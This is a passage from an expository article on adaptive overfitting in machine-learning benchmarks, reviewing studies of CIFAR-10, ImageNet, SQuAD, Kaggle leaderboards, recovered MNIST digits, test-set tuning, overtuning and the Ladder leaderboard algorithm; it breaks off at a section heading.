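The same shift explains the slope on the ordinary scale. A normal curve is highest in the middle, so a small increase in skill changes accuracy most when accuracy is near 50%. Harder pictures bring a strong model's accuracy closer to 50%, so extra skill raises its accuracy more on the new set than on the old. For a weak model the reverse is true. With a shift of 0.34, the gains are equal at an old accuracy of about 57%, which is almost exactly AlexNet's. From Fisher vectors to AlexNet, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on the old set and only 19.9 on the new (a slope of 0.93), while above AlexNet the slope is 1.07. Most of the ImageNet models are above AlexNet, which helps explain why the fitted line has a slope greater than 1.

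Recht and colleagues stress that this model is an illustration and shouldn't be taken as the true explanation. It describes each classifier by a single number, so it can't represent one that is unusually good at dogs and bad at trucks. It shows only that harder pictures could be enough to produce both the drop in accuracy and the linear trend.

An earlier version, which Recht and colleagues proposed in 2018, fits the results less well. It assumes that a test set contains easy and hard pictures, and that every model's error rate is κ times as high on the hard ones. If a model's error rate on easy pictures is e and hard pictures make up a share p of the set, its overall error rate is e(1 − p + κp). A new set with more hard pictures would then multiply every model's error rate by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, the factor ranged from below two to about three and tended to be larger for better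 models.

### What made the new pictures harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the distribution gap came from the way people had selected the pictures. To test how much this could matter, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. For one, they drew ten pictures per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and for the other, they took the ten in each class that workers had ticked most often.

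| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most often ticked per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from one source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them, about as much as it does between the worst and best convolutional networks since AlexNet. On the pictures that annotators selected most often, models even did slightly better than on the original set. For each set, plotting models' new scores against their old ones still gave points close to a line.

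These results show that selection can matter a great deal, but they make the main result harder to understand. The first set has nearly the same average selection frequency as the original pictures, so on this measure it should have been about equally hard, yet accuracy still fell by almost 12 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would tick a picture, and the errors don't average out when the estimates are used to choose the pictures.

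For example, suppose 90% of workers would tick a good picture and 60% would tick a mediocre one. The raw Flickr pool has ten mediocre pictures for every good one, while ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered it, has ten good pictures for every mediocre one. We show each picture to ten workers and keep those with nine or ten ticks. A good picture gets that many 74% of the time, and a mediocre one 5% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the ImageNet pictures we keep are mediocre, compared with 39% of the Flickr pictures, because the Flickr pool had so many mediocre pictures and some got enough ticks by chance. Even when we match the two groups by number of ticks, the Flickr pictures are therefore worse on average.

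Engstrom and colleagues calculated this for a smoother version, in which the true selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Matching with n workers then produces a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet, and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the unfiltered share is 29%. Adding workers reduces this share, but no finite number brings it to zero.

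Engstrom and colleagues then showed each old and new picture to 40 fresh workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new pictures were about five points lower, though they had earlier seemed two points higher. Both averages were higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues had screened their workers more strictly. The bias also appears in the original study's data. When they matched pictures using five workers instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

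Engstrom and colleagues estimated how much of the drop this explains by reweighting the new pictures so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. Using the new measurements directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but some bias remained because 40 workers are also a finite sample. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and modelling the true frequencies explicitly reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. On this last estimate, the selection of pictures accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

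The correction also reduced the slope for the models they tested, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so even on the ordinary scale there is no longer clear evidence that better models lost less accuracy. A plateau would still require a slope near zero, far below the corrected estimate.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the pictures or from adaptive overfitting, and Engstrom and colleagues couldn't separate the two. They also point to two biases they didn't account for, which might shrink the remainder further. One is that some workers tick pictures more freely than others, which adds noise. The other is that two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original pictures, while only the second group had approved the new ones.

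The cause of the CIFAR-10 drop is less clear. Recht and colleagues tried several explanations:

- Retuning the main training settings of one network raised its accuracy on the new pictures only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new pictures to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%.
- Networks that they trained to tell old pictures from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
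- Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that models found hardest in each set. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones.

Neither people nor networks could easily spot what makes the new CIFAR-10 pictures harder for models. The authors still think a distribution gap is the most likely cause, but the evidence for it is more the pattern of accuracy drops than any visible difference between the old and new pictures.

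### An inflation shared by all models

This pattern can rule out an adaptivity gap that grows with a model's score, but Recht and colleagues concede that it can't rule out one that is the same for every model. Such a gap would shift the whole line without changing its slope or the models' ranking.

The drops do put a rough limit on such a shared inflation. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, so the inflation could exceed that only if the new pictures were easier for this model than the old ones, or if it scored well on them by chance. For ImageNet, the 3.6 points left after the correction by Engstrom and colleagues give a similar limit, again assuming that the new pictures weren't easier in some other respect.

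Recht and colleagues also ran a more direct test of adaptive overfitting. They divided the CIFAR-10 training pictures into five parts, held out one part at a time, added the old test pictures to the training data in its place, and trained three networks from scratch. If researchers had designed these networks to suit the 10,000 test pictures, the networks should have done worse on the held-out pictures, which had never served as the test set, but they did not.

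| Network | Original test set | Five held-out parts of the training set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |

A ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave the same result, with a top-5 accuracy of 92.5% on the validation set and about 92.6% on each of five held-out parts of the training set. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the idea that all models' scores were inflated by several points, because researchers had also adjusted their designs to train quickly and accurately on the training images, so those images weren't completely fresh. ImageNet's training and validation images also come from partly different sources.

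Recht and colleagues thought a proper test would need new examples from exactly the same distribution. Kaggle competitions and later experiments with deliberate tuning on the test set could provide these.

### Question answering

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of images, so their resistance to overfitting might have been specific to images. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the experiment with text. They used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which had attracted intense competition since its release in 2016. Each example pairs a Wikipedia passage with a question whose answer is a phrase in that passage. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when a model's answer shares words with a correct one.

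SQuAD has a public development set with answers, which researchers use heavily for tuning, and a hidden test set. Teams upload their models to a server that scores them on the hidden set, so Miller and colleagues could rerun more than 100 models exactly as submitted.

For the new test set, they picked 48 unused articles from the 10,000 that the SQuAD team had sampled. They used the text from around June 2016 to avoid later edits, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to write questions and answers under nearly the same instructions. This produced 7,938 questions.

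On average, a model's score on the new Wikipedia questions differed from its old score by only 1.5 points. The old scores predicted the new ones almost perfectly, along a line with a slope of 0.92. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

The slope of 0.92 is below one, though, so stronger models tended to lose a little more. XLNet, the best model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while the much weaker BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 76.5. Adaptive overfitting would cause a difference in this direction. The difference looks larger on the probit scale, where the slope between these two models is about 0.77.

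Human scores also fell on the new questions, which suggests a cause other than adaptive overfitting. After practising on 500 training examples, Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set. They scored 95.1 on the original development set and 92.4 on the new Wikipedia questions, almost exactly the same as XLNet's scores. Years of selection on the SQuAD leaderboard could not have inflated the human scores, so their drop probably means that the new questions, or the answers counted as correct, make very high scores slightly harder to reach. The comparison is rough because the samples were small.

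The development set provides another check because it has been much more exposed to tuning than the hidden test set. Scores on the two sets match closely, with a slope of 0.97. If tuning had inflated every model's development score, those scores would be higher across the board. Contamination was easy to see in three models, which had much better development scores. Miller and colleagues found that their makers had trained them directly on the development set.

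They then used the same procedure to build test sets from three other kinds of text.

| Source of the passages | Models' average drop in F1 | Slope | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | about 1.5 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 1.19 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 3.0 |

A model's SQuAD score predicted its accuracy on unseen Wikipedia passages well, but greatly overstated its accuracy on product reviews. Adaptive overfitting can't explain this gap, because the same models kept nearly all of their accuracy on new Wikipedia text. The reviews also weren't simply harder to understand, since people lost only three points on them. Miller and colleagues found that differences in answer types, sentence complexity and the amount of reasoning required explained little of the drop.

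Models that scored higher on SQuAD usually scored higher on the other texts too, with exceptions. XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times articles, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores, including a close variant of XLNet. Training on more varied data sometimes helped. Delphi, a model trained on six question-answering datasets, beat every SQuAD-trained model on the Reddit and Amazon questions, though it still scored well below humans. Many other models with the same broader training were hardly more robust than those trained on SQuAD alone.

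## Kaggle competitions and deliberate tuning on the test set

Recht and colleagues couldn't fully separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, because their new pictures differed slightly from the old ones. Kaggle's format avoids this problem. In most competitions, the organizers split the test examples at random into a public and a private part. Contestants receive all the examples without labels, don't know which part each one belongs to, and submit predictions for the whole set. They see only their public scores until the deadline. Kaggle then reveals the private scores, which decide the winner.

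The public and private parts of the test set come from the same distribution, so there is no distribution gap. A submission's public and private scores therefore differ only because of the adaptivity gap and the sampling errors of the two parts. Sampling errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so a consistent difference between the scores measures the adaptivity gap.

### The 120 competitions

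*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) applied this comparison to Kaggle's published records. It covers 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and a scoring rule shared by at least ten competitions. It focuses on the 34 scored by plain accuracy, because when accuracy is measured on a known number of examples, the difference expected by chance between the two scores can be calculated.

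The four accuracy competitions with the most submissions give an idea of the scale.

| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Scores about equal |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public about 1 point higher |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private about 1 point higher |
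| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Scores about equal |

Roelofs and colleagues first plotted each submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. Widespread overfitting would flatten the line fitted to these points. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the line ran close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The exception was a competition on detecting surfaces with a robot, whose organizers confirmed that the split between public and private test data had not been properly random.

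Overfitting in the speech competition was far from the worst case. Contestants made nearly eight submissions for every public example. With that many random lists of labels, a single attacker could use the boosting attack to reach a public score of about 99% on a two-class test of the same size. Speech recognition has more classes, which makes an attack harder, but the best submissions scored slightly higher on the private part than on the public part.

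Any overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public accuracy, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the plots for the top 10%. The lines were further from the diagonal, sometimes above and sometimes below, but the deviations were typically less than one percentage point.

They also averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions in each competition. In 29 competitions, the average was within about two points of zero, with roughly as many above as below. The other five had larger differences, and each had an obvious problem:

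- The robot competition had the faulty split.
- One competition had a public part of only 90 examples.
- Two had private parts of 100 and 209 examples.
- One had about 4,000 examples, but they were all brain recordings from just seven people.

With 90 examples, the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Having recordings from only seven people can cause a similar problem, because recordings from the same person resemble each other, and 4,000 of them contain much less information than 4,000 independent examples. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five competitions as outliers.

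This is reasonable for the faulty split, but less so for the small public part. Theory predicts the most adaptive overfitting on small test sets, and scores there are too noisy to show whether it happened. The finding therefore mainly concerns large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

The other 86 competitions used scoring rules such as log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions. Their plots looked similar, with more scatter among the top submissions. Kaggle had released only total scores for them, so Roelofs and colleagues couldn't calculate how much of the scatter was due to chance.

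### More small p-values than chance predicts

For the accuracy competitions they could do this calculation, and the results are less reassuring. They held each submission's total number of mistakes on the whole test set fixed and imagined splitting that set at random into public and private parts of the actual sizes. The p-value is the probability that such a split would produce a gap between public and private accuracy at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

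Take a submission that is right on 55% of the Allstate examples, about the level of the best ones. Under a random split, the gap has a standard deviation of

√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/59,657 + 1/139,199)) = 0.0024,

or 0.24 percentage points. A one-point gap is about four standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 splits.

If chance were the only cause of the gaps, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of submissions would have a p-value below 0.05. Among the four largest competitions, this was roughly true for the voting competition and for each team's first submission in the speech and Cdiscount competitions. The other cases had many more small p-values than chance predicts. Small p-values were most common in the top 10%, less common among all submissions, and least common among first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, since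 first submissions have had the least feedback.

The small p-values could have causes other than adaptive overfitting. The calculation treats each submission as if it had its own random split, but all submissions to a competition share one. If the public part has slightly easier examples, thousands of similar models will show the same gap, and each will get a small p-value. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that this happened, because many contestants use the same standard software. Ranking submissions by public accuracy also favours those that were lucky on the public part, which would produce some excess in the top 10% even if nobody had reacted to a score. In the speech competition, the gap among the top submissions is in the opposite direction from what overfitting would produce.

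Some of the excess is probably real adaptive overfitting. But with nearly 200,000 test examples, even a very small gap gives a tiny p-value, so the size of the gap matters more here than its statistical significance. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some competitions show mild overfitting, but that it has little effect on which submissions rank near the top or how well they do on private data.

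### Leaders who fell

Kaggle contestants call the moment when private scores replace public ones the "shake-up", and some of them fall far in the rankings. But rank changes are a poor measure of overfitting, because sampling error alone can reshuffle hundreds of teams that have almost the same score. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores instead.

The 2014 Higgs boson challenge is a clearer case. Nearly 2,000 participants tried to distinguish simulated particle collisions that had produced a Higgs boson from similar-looking background events. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) reports that the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. The team had openly used a semi-automatic method to adjust its parameters and raise its public score.

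The scoring rule made this easier. It was roughly s/√b, where s is the weighted number of real Higgs events a team selected and b is the weighted number of background events it let through. The best strategy is to reject nearly all the background, so the score depends heavily on a small share of the events and is noisier than accuracy. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin show how each team's score changed as it let more background through. The leader's public curve had a sharp peak that was missing from its private curve, which means the team had found a setting that suited those particular public events.

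The winner, Gabor Melis, attributed his edge to careful nested cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher divides the training data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The nested version uses an inner round to choose the settings and an outer round to estimate how well the chosen model works on data that played no role in the choice. This gave Melis an estimate that didn't depend on the public leaderboard. The top ten were close together, so the leader's fall of seven places probably reflected only a small difference in score.

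Tuning to the public score can do more damage when the private data come from a different period. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), an analysis written for a Kaggle hackathon without peer review, describes a competition to forecast 28 days of Walmart sales. Many top teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05. These teams expected sales to rise in June 2016 as they had in earlier years, but they didn't. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had avoided the multiplier rose by thousands of places.

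The multiplier improved the proxy but hurt the target, as in a strong Goodhart effect. The main cause was the distribution gap between the public period and the next, not adaptive overfitting in the sense used here, because the multiplier would probably also have improved forecasts for a fresh sample of products from the public period.

Bönisch and Losaria also calculate that private scores typically differ from public ones by 5–10% of the range of public scores. This figure doesn't show whether private scores were better or worse, and it includes competitions whose private data come from a later period than the public data, so it doesn't measure the adaptivity gap.

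### What contestants are paid for

Perhaps Kaggle contestants overfitted so little because it would have cost them prize money. Prizes go to the best private scores, and contestants know that anyone who tunes too closely to the public part of the test set may fall in the final ranking, as the Higgs leader did. This gives them good reason to rely on their own cross-validation. A researcher with a new ImageNet model doesn't face that risk, because the reused test set decides how good the paper looks and no private score follows.

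This is the most serious objection to using Kaggle as evidence about research benchmarks. The gaps Roelofs and colleagues measured are still correct, but they come from people who had an incentive to be careful. We can't infer from them what the same people would have done if the public score had decided the prize.

But the incentive can't have removed all tuning to the public part of the test set, since the Higgs and Walmart teams did it despite the risk. Roelofs and colleagues also counted every submission before the deadline, including experimental ones that contestants didn't intend to rely on. And on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SQuAD, where researchers were rewarded for their score on the reused test set, gains still carried over to new test sets.

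A public leaderboard with a small hidden check gives a more direct comparison. In one task from MS MARCO, a set of search benchmarks from Microsoft, systems rank web documents by their relevance to a query. The official ranking used 5,793 queries. Entrants also had to run their systems on further queries that didn't count towards it. In their paper *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) used 45 of these, which no prize depended on, as a private test.

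The bootstrap measures how much a ranking depends on chance by drawing many samples from the original queries, with repetition. On the public queries, the top system stayed first in 91% of the samples. On the 45 private queries, its average rank was third or fourth out of about 40, depending on the scoring rule, and fifth or sixth with more thorough relevance labels.

This could be mild overfitting, but 45 queries is a very small sample, and some competitors may have trained on the more thorough kind of label. The institution behind the top system had made only two submissions, while the most active one had made 12. Craswell and colleagues doubt that a system could remain in the top five of 40 if overfitting alone had put it there. They also limited each group to two submissions a month, so their leaderboard isn't evidence of what unlimited tuning would do.

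### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers have tuned on it without any such limit for about 25 years, with all its labels public. Its makers originally prepared 60,000 test digits but kept only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were too slow to handle the full set comfortably. The other 50,000, which would make an ideal holdout, then disappeared.

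In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered MNIST's 50,000 lost test digits by working out how the dataset's makers had processed an older collection of digits from NIST, the US standards institute. They also reconstructed the 10,000 familiar test digits, which makes two comparisons possible. The difference between a classifier's scores on the original and reconstructed versions of those 10,000 digits shows the effect of small errors in the reconstruction. The difference between its scores on the reconstructed 10,000 and the reconstructed 50,000 can then show the effect of reuse.

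Error rates differed slightly between the recovered digits and the familiar ones, but the classifiers ranked in broadly the same order. The larger set also gives more precise estimates. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 digits and 0.09 on 50,000.

The MNIST result avoids the incentive objection and most of the distribution gap, but MNIST is an easy task on which good models differ by fractions of a percentage point.

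### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In all of these cases, we have to infer what researchers did from their scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) instead deliberately tuned models on the test set, which textbooks forbid, and measured the consequences. They note that the practice is common. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular software library, tests the model on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that does best, even though those images usually serve as the test set.

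They used CIFAR-10, a simplified variant of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three small language tasks (MRPC, RTE and CoLA), with eight model designs for each. For every design, they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Pool all the labelled examples and draw a training set from them at random, with repetition. About 37% of the examples are never drawn. Half of these become a validation set and the other half a test set.
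2. Pick 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, along with the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. Train a model with each combination.
3. Choose one model by its accuracy on the validation set and one by its accuracy on the test set.
4. Subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's.

This required training 36,000 models. The difference in step 4 can't be negative, because the second model is the one with the highest test accuracy. The average difference is the adaptivity gap. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, so choosing by either one should give equally good models on average. Any remaining advantage for the second model must therefore come from an inflated score.

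| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Runs with no inflation | Designs with inflation below run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 48.3% | 8 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 41.2% | 8 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 | 12.9% | 4 of 8 |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 509 | 1.8 | 25.8% | 7 of 8 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 20.0% | 8 of 8 |

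On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set raised accuracy by about 0.125 percentage points. If the 30 models had been equally good and had made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would have gained about 0.46 percentage points by chance.

Tuning on the test set gained nothing in 116 of the 240 CIFAR-10 runs, and in all but two of these, both methods had picked the same model. If 30 models were equally good, the two methods would pick the same one by chance in only about one run in 30. So when they agreed, it was usually because one combination of hyperparameters was good enough to come first on both sets. The two methods agreed less often on the small language tasks, where the scores are noisier.

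Fregonara and colleagues compare the inflation with run-to-run noise, the standard deviation of a design's test accuracy across repeats of the whole procedure with new data splits and random choices. The average inflation was smaller than this noise in 20 of the 24 cases on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of the 16 on the other two tasks. They also report that the inflation is statistically significant for every design, which means little because the inflation can't be negative.

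The inflation is more harmful than the comparison with noise suggests, because tuning on the test set only raises scores, whereas noise can also lower them. On MRPC, the best design scored 86.2% when tuned without the test set, and the runner-up scored 86.0%. If the runner-up's team alone had tuned on the test set, it would have reported 87.1% and appeared to win.

When everyone tunes in the same way, this problem almost disappears. On CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, the order of the eight designs was identical under both methods. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring designs swapped places in each, and both pairs were too close to tell apart. The inflation was close to uniform, and comparing slopes on old and new test sets can't detect inflation of that kind.

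Fregonara and colleagues then scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 pictures of CIFAR-10.1. The models chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, so tuning on the test set made almost no difference to accuracy on the new pictures. When they used CIFAR-10.1 itself to choose the models, the average rose to 86.55%. This inflation of about 0.4 points is more than three times the inflation on the original pictures, but it is about what sampling error would produce, because CIFAR-10.1 is smaller and its pictures are harder.

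The experiment measures only the effect of picking the best of many models, because random search doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Thirty trials is also a small number. A rerun of one MNIST-1D network with 100 trials and larger data splits gave similar results, but a research community runs many thousands of trials over several years and builds on the winners. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover a single search and leave out this accumulated selection.

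### When more tuning makes the model worse

An inflated score is misleading, but the model may still be the best one found. For Goodhart's law, inflation matters less than whether a search ever replaces a good model with a worse one because the worse one scores higher. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and looked for it in the published records of seven large studies. In these records, the search chose models by their validation scores, and a separate test set measured how good the chosen models were.

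At each point in a hyperparameter search, the current choice is the combination with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the amount by which its true error exceeds the lowest true error of any earlier choice. If the first choice has a true error of 20%, a later one 16%, and the final one 17%, the search has overtuned by one percentage point. Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement over the first choice, here four points, to get a relative overtuning of 0.25. If the final choice had a true error of 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25. They call anything above 1 severe, because the final choice is then worse than the first.

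About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. Overtuning was severe in about 10%. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning never improved true performance by more than a tenth of a percentage point (or the equivalent on other scales), because calculating relative overtuning would mean dividing by an improvement of zero or nearly zero. Those searches had little progress to lose, though the final choice could still have been worse than the first.

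Overtuning varied widely between studies. One showed almost none, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% did so severely. Schneider and colleagues are most concerned about small datasets, where validation scores are noisy. Their method may somewhat overstate the problem because it compares the final choice with whichever earlier choice did best on a finite test set, and that earlier choice may have done best by luck.

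Even so, severe overtuning is a strong Goodhart effect that occurs in ordinary practice, without an attacker or random labels. The amounts can be tiny. For example, if tuning can improve a model by only 0.2 points, a single unlucky choice can cancel that gain and leave the model slightly worse than before tuning.

A search method can inflate validation scores more than another without choosing worse models. According to Schneider and colleagues, a 2025 study by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn used 64 datasets to compare random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimization overfitted the validation data more, and the part of its overfitting that came from adapting to earlier scores grew with the number of trials. Yet the models it chose did slightly better on separate test data than those from random search.

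## First explanation: researchers use little of the feedback

The boosting attack needs the scores of all its random lists. Researchers can see equally detailed scores, but they may ignore most of the detail. If they respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best, very little information about the test set reaches their next models. Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm, the Ladder, and proved how much it protects against overfitting.

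### The Ladder algorithm

The organizer keeps the test labels hidden, chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's accuracy on the test set.
2. If it beats the published best score by more than one step, round it to the nearest whole step and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Here is how the leaderboard would treat seven invented submissions.

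| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Published best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2 | 90 |
| 2 | 90.7 | 90 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 90 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 91 |
| 5 | 91.9 | 91 |
| 6 | 92.3 | 92 |
| 7 | 92.2 | 92 |

The contestants see only the last column, so they can't tell that submission 2 was better than submission 3 or use that difference to design submission 4. The boosting attack fails for the same reason. Once one random list has set a record, few others beat it by enough to change the published score, and each new record makes the next one less likely. Blum and Hardt estimate that k random lists produce only about log k records. In their simulation, the attacker combined only the record-setting lists, and the published score still rose no more than we would expect from picking the luckiest of k lists.

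The Ladder can do this because it provides less information than a normal leaderboard. The published number should be close to the population accuracy of the best model so far, but contestants learn nothing precise about the other models. Hardt and Ullman's hardness results are about answering every question accurately, so they don't apply here.

### Why a few records reveal so little

Suppose a leaderboard publishes exact scores for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 test examples. Each score has about 10,000 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits of information, and all 1,000 scores can carry about 13,000 bits.

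If the Ladder uses a one-point step and starts from a score of 90%, there can be at most ten new records. We can reconstruct everything the leaderboard showed from which submissions set a record (10 bits each) and what the new scores were (3 or 4 bits each), because every other round repeats the old score. This takes fewer than 150 bits in total.

Now assume that the contestant's next model depends only on what the leaderboard has shown. There are then at most 2^150 models that this contestant could ever submit, whatever the test set contains. We can treat them as a list that somebody wrote down before seeing the test set, so the standard guarantee for fixed lists applies. With B bits, 2^B takes the place of k, and the probability of any error above ε is at most

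2 · 2^B · e^(−2ε²n).

To keep this probability small, ε has to be about √(B ln 2 / 2n). The list is very long, but ε grows only with the square root of the logarithm of its length. For B = 150 and n = 10,000, ε is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

In general, scores can start anywhere between 0 and 1, so a step of size η allows about 1/η records and B is roughly (1/η) · log₂(k/η). A small step allows many records and makes ε larger. A large step makes the published score itself coarse. Blum and Hardt balance the two and get a worst-case error of order

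(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error from the boosting attack on exact scores grows as √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error below about √(log k / n), even if contestants fix all their models in advance.

This guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test examples, the best step size is about five points, and the bound on the total error is about 16 points. For a million submissions, the bound is about 19 points. Roelofs and colleagues found gaps of around one point or less in most large Kaggle competitions, so the theorem explains why more submissions need not do much more harm, but not why the harm was so small.

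Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the error from n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An error of one percentage point then requires a million examples at the old rate and 100,000 at the new one, compared with 10,000 if contestants had fixed their models in advance.

The improvement comes from adding noise both to the comparison with the old record and to the published score. Without noise, an attacker who already knows some of the labels can set a record with nearly every submission by answering the known examples wrongly at first and correcting a few more each time, while guessing at random on the rest. Each published score then reveals how good the random guesses were. Hardt proved that no leaderboard whose published scores stay very close to the actual test scores can beat the n^(−1/3) rate. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation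 of 3/√n, or three percentage points for 10,000 examples, removed most of the bias from a majority-vote attack.

### A test on real submissions

A five-point step would be useless in a competition where the top teams differ by a tenth of a point. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a version that calculates the step from the models' errors. A new model has to beat the current best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across the n test examples, of the difference between the two models' errors. The more pictures that only one of the two models gets right, the larger s is. If there are 400 such pictures out of 10,000, s is about 0.2 and the step is 0.2 points. This is a lenient test, with a significance level of roughly 0.15. Blum and Hardt describe its use here as mainly heuristic, because the usual theory assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the models.

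Blum and Hardt ran this version on the 1,785 usable submissions from Kaggle's photo quality competition and recalculated both leaderboards. The rankings hardly changed. Among the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped on the private leaderboard, and only places five to seven changed order on the public one. These differences were too small to matter. When Blum and Hardt compared each of the ten best public submissions with the leader on the private data, only two differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests.

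The experiment shows that an organizer can hide most scores and still rank the contestants well. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result can't show that the Ladder prevents it. Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard had also given the contestants a precise score for every submission. If limited feedback protected them from overfitting, they must have used only a little of the feedback they received.

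### Whether researchers follow the rule unprompted

Blum and Hardt suggest at the end of their paper that if every analyst uses the holdout only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, together they "effectively simulate" the Ladder. Recht and colleagues cited this analysis in 2018 as possible support for the idea that competition on a shared test set resists overfitting.

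A network that clearly beats the record gets published and copied, while hundreds of unsuccessful variants are forgotten. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, the best ImageNet accuracy rose by 26 points. If a model has to beat the previous record by at least one point to count as a new one, there were at most 26 records, however many models people tried. If they evaluated 10,000 models, the list of records contains about 480 bits of information. On 50,000 images, the formula above then limits ε to about 6 points.

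But this calculation depends heavily on the step. With a step of a tenth of a point, there could be 264 records, and the limit rises to about 20 points. Researchers do care about differences that small, as refinements such as Cutout show. Within a project, people also see the exact score of every variant they try, and some keep the best one even if it scores only slightly higher than the others.

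The gains carried over to new pictures anyway. So either researchers' actual use of feedback is much less harmful than the worst case the formula allows for, or something else prevented overfitting. The rival explanation is that the models people try are too few and too similar to overfit much. It predicts the same straight line, and Recht and colleagues could not decide between the two. They mention one relevant observation, that convolutional networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, which fits the rival explanation better. They thought progress would require benchmarks on which adaptive overfitting occurs naturally. Another approach would be to vary how much feedback people get and see whether the overfitting changes, which is easier with AI research agents than with humans.

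### Analysts who forget

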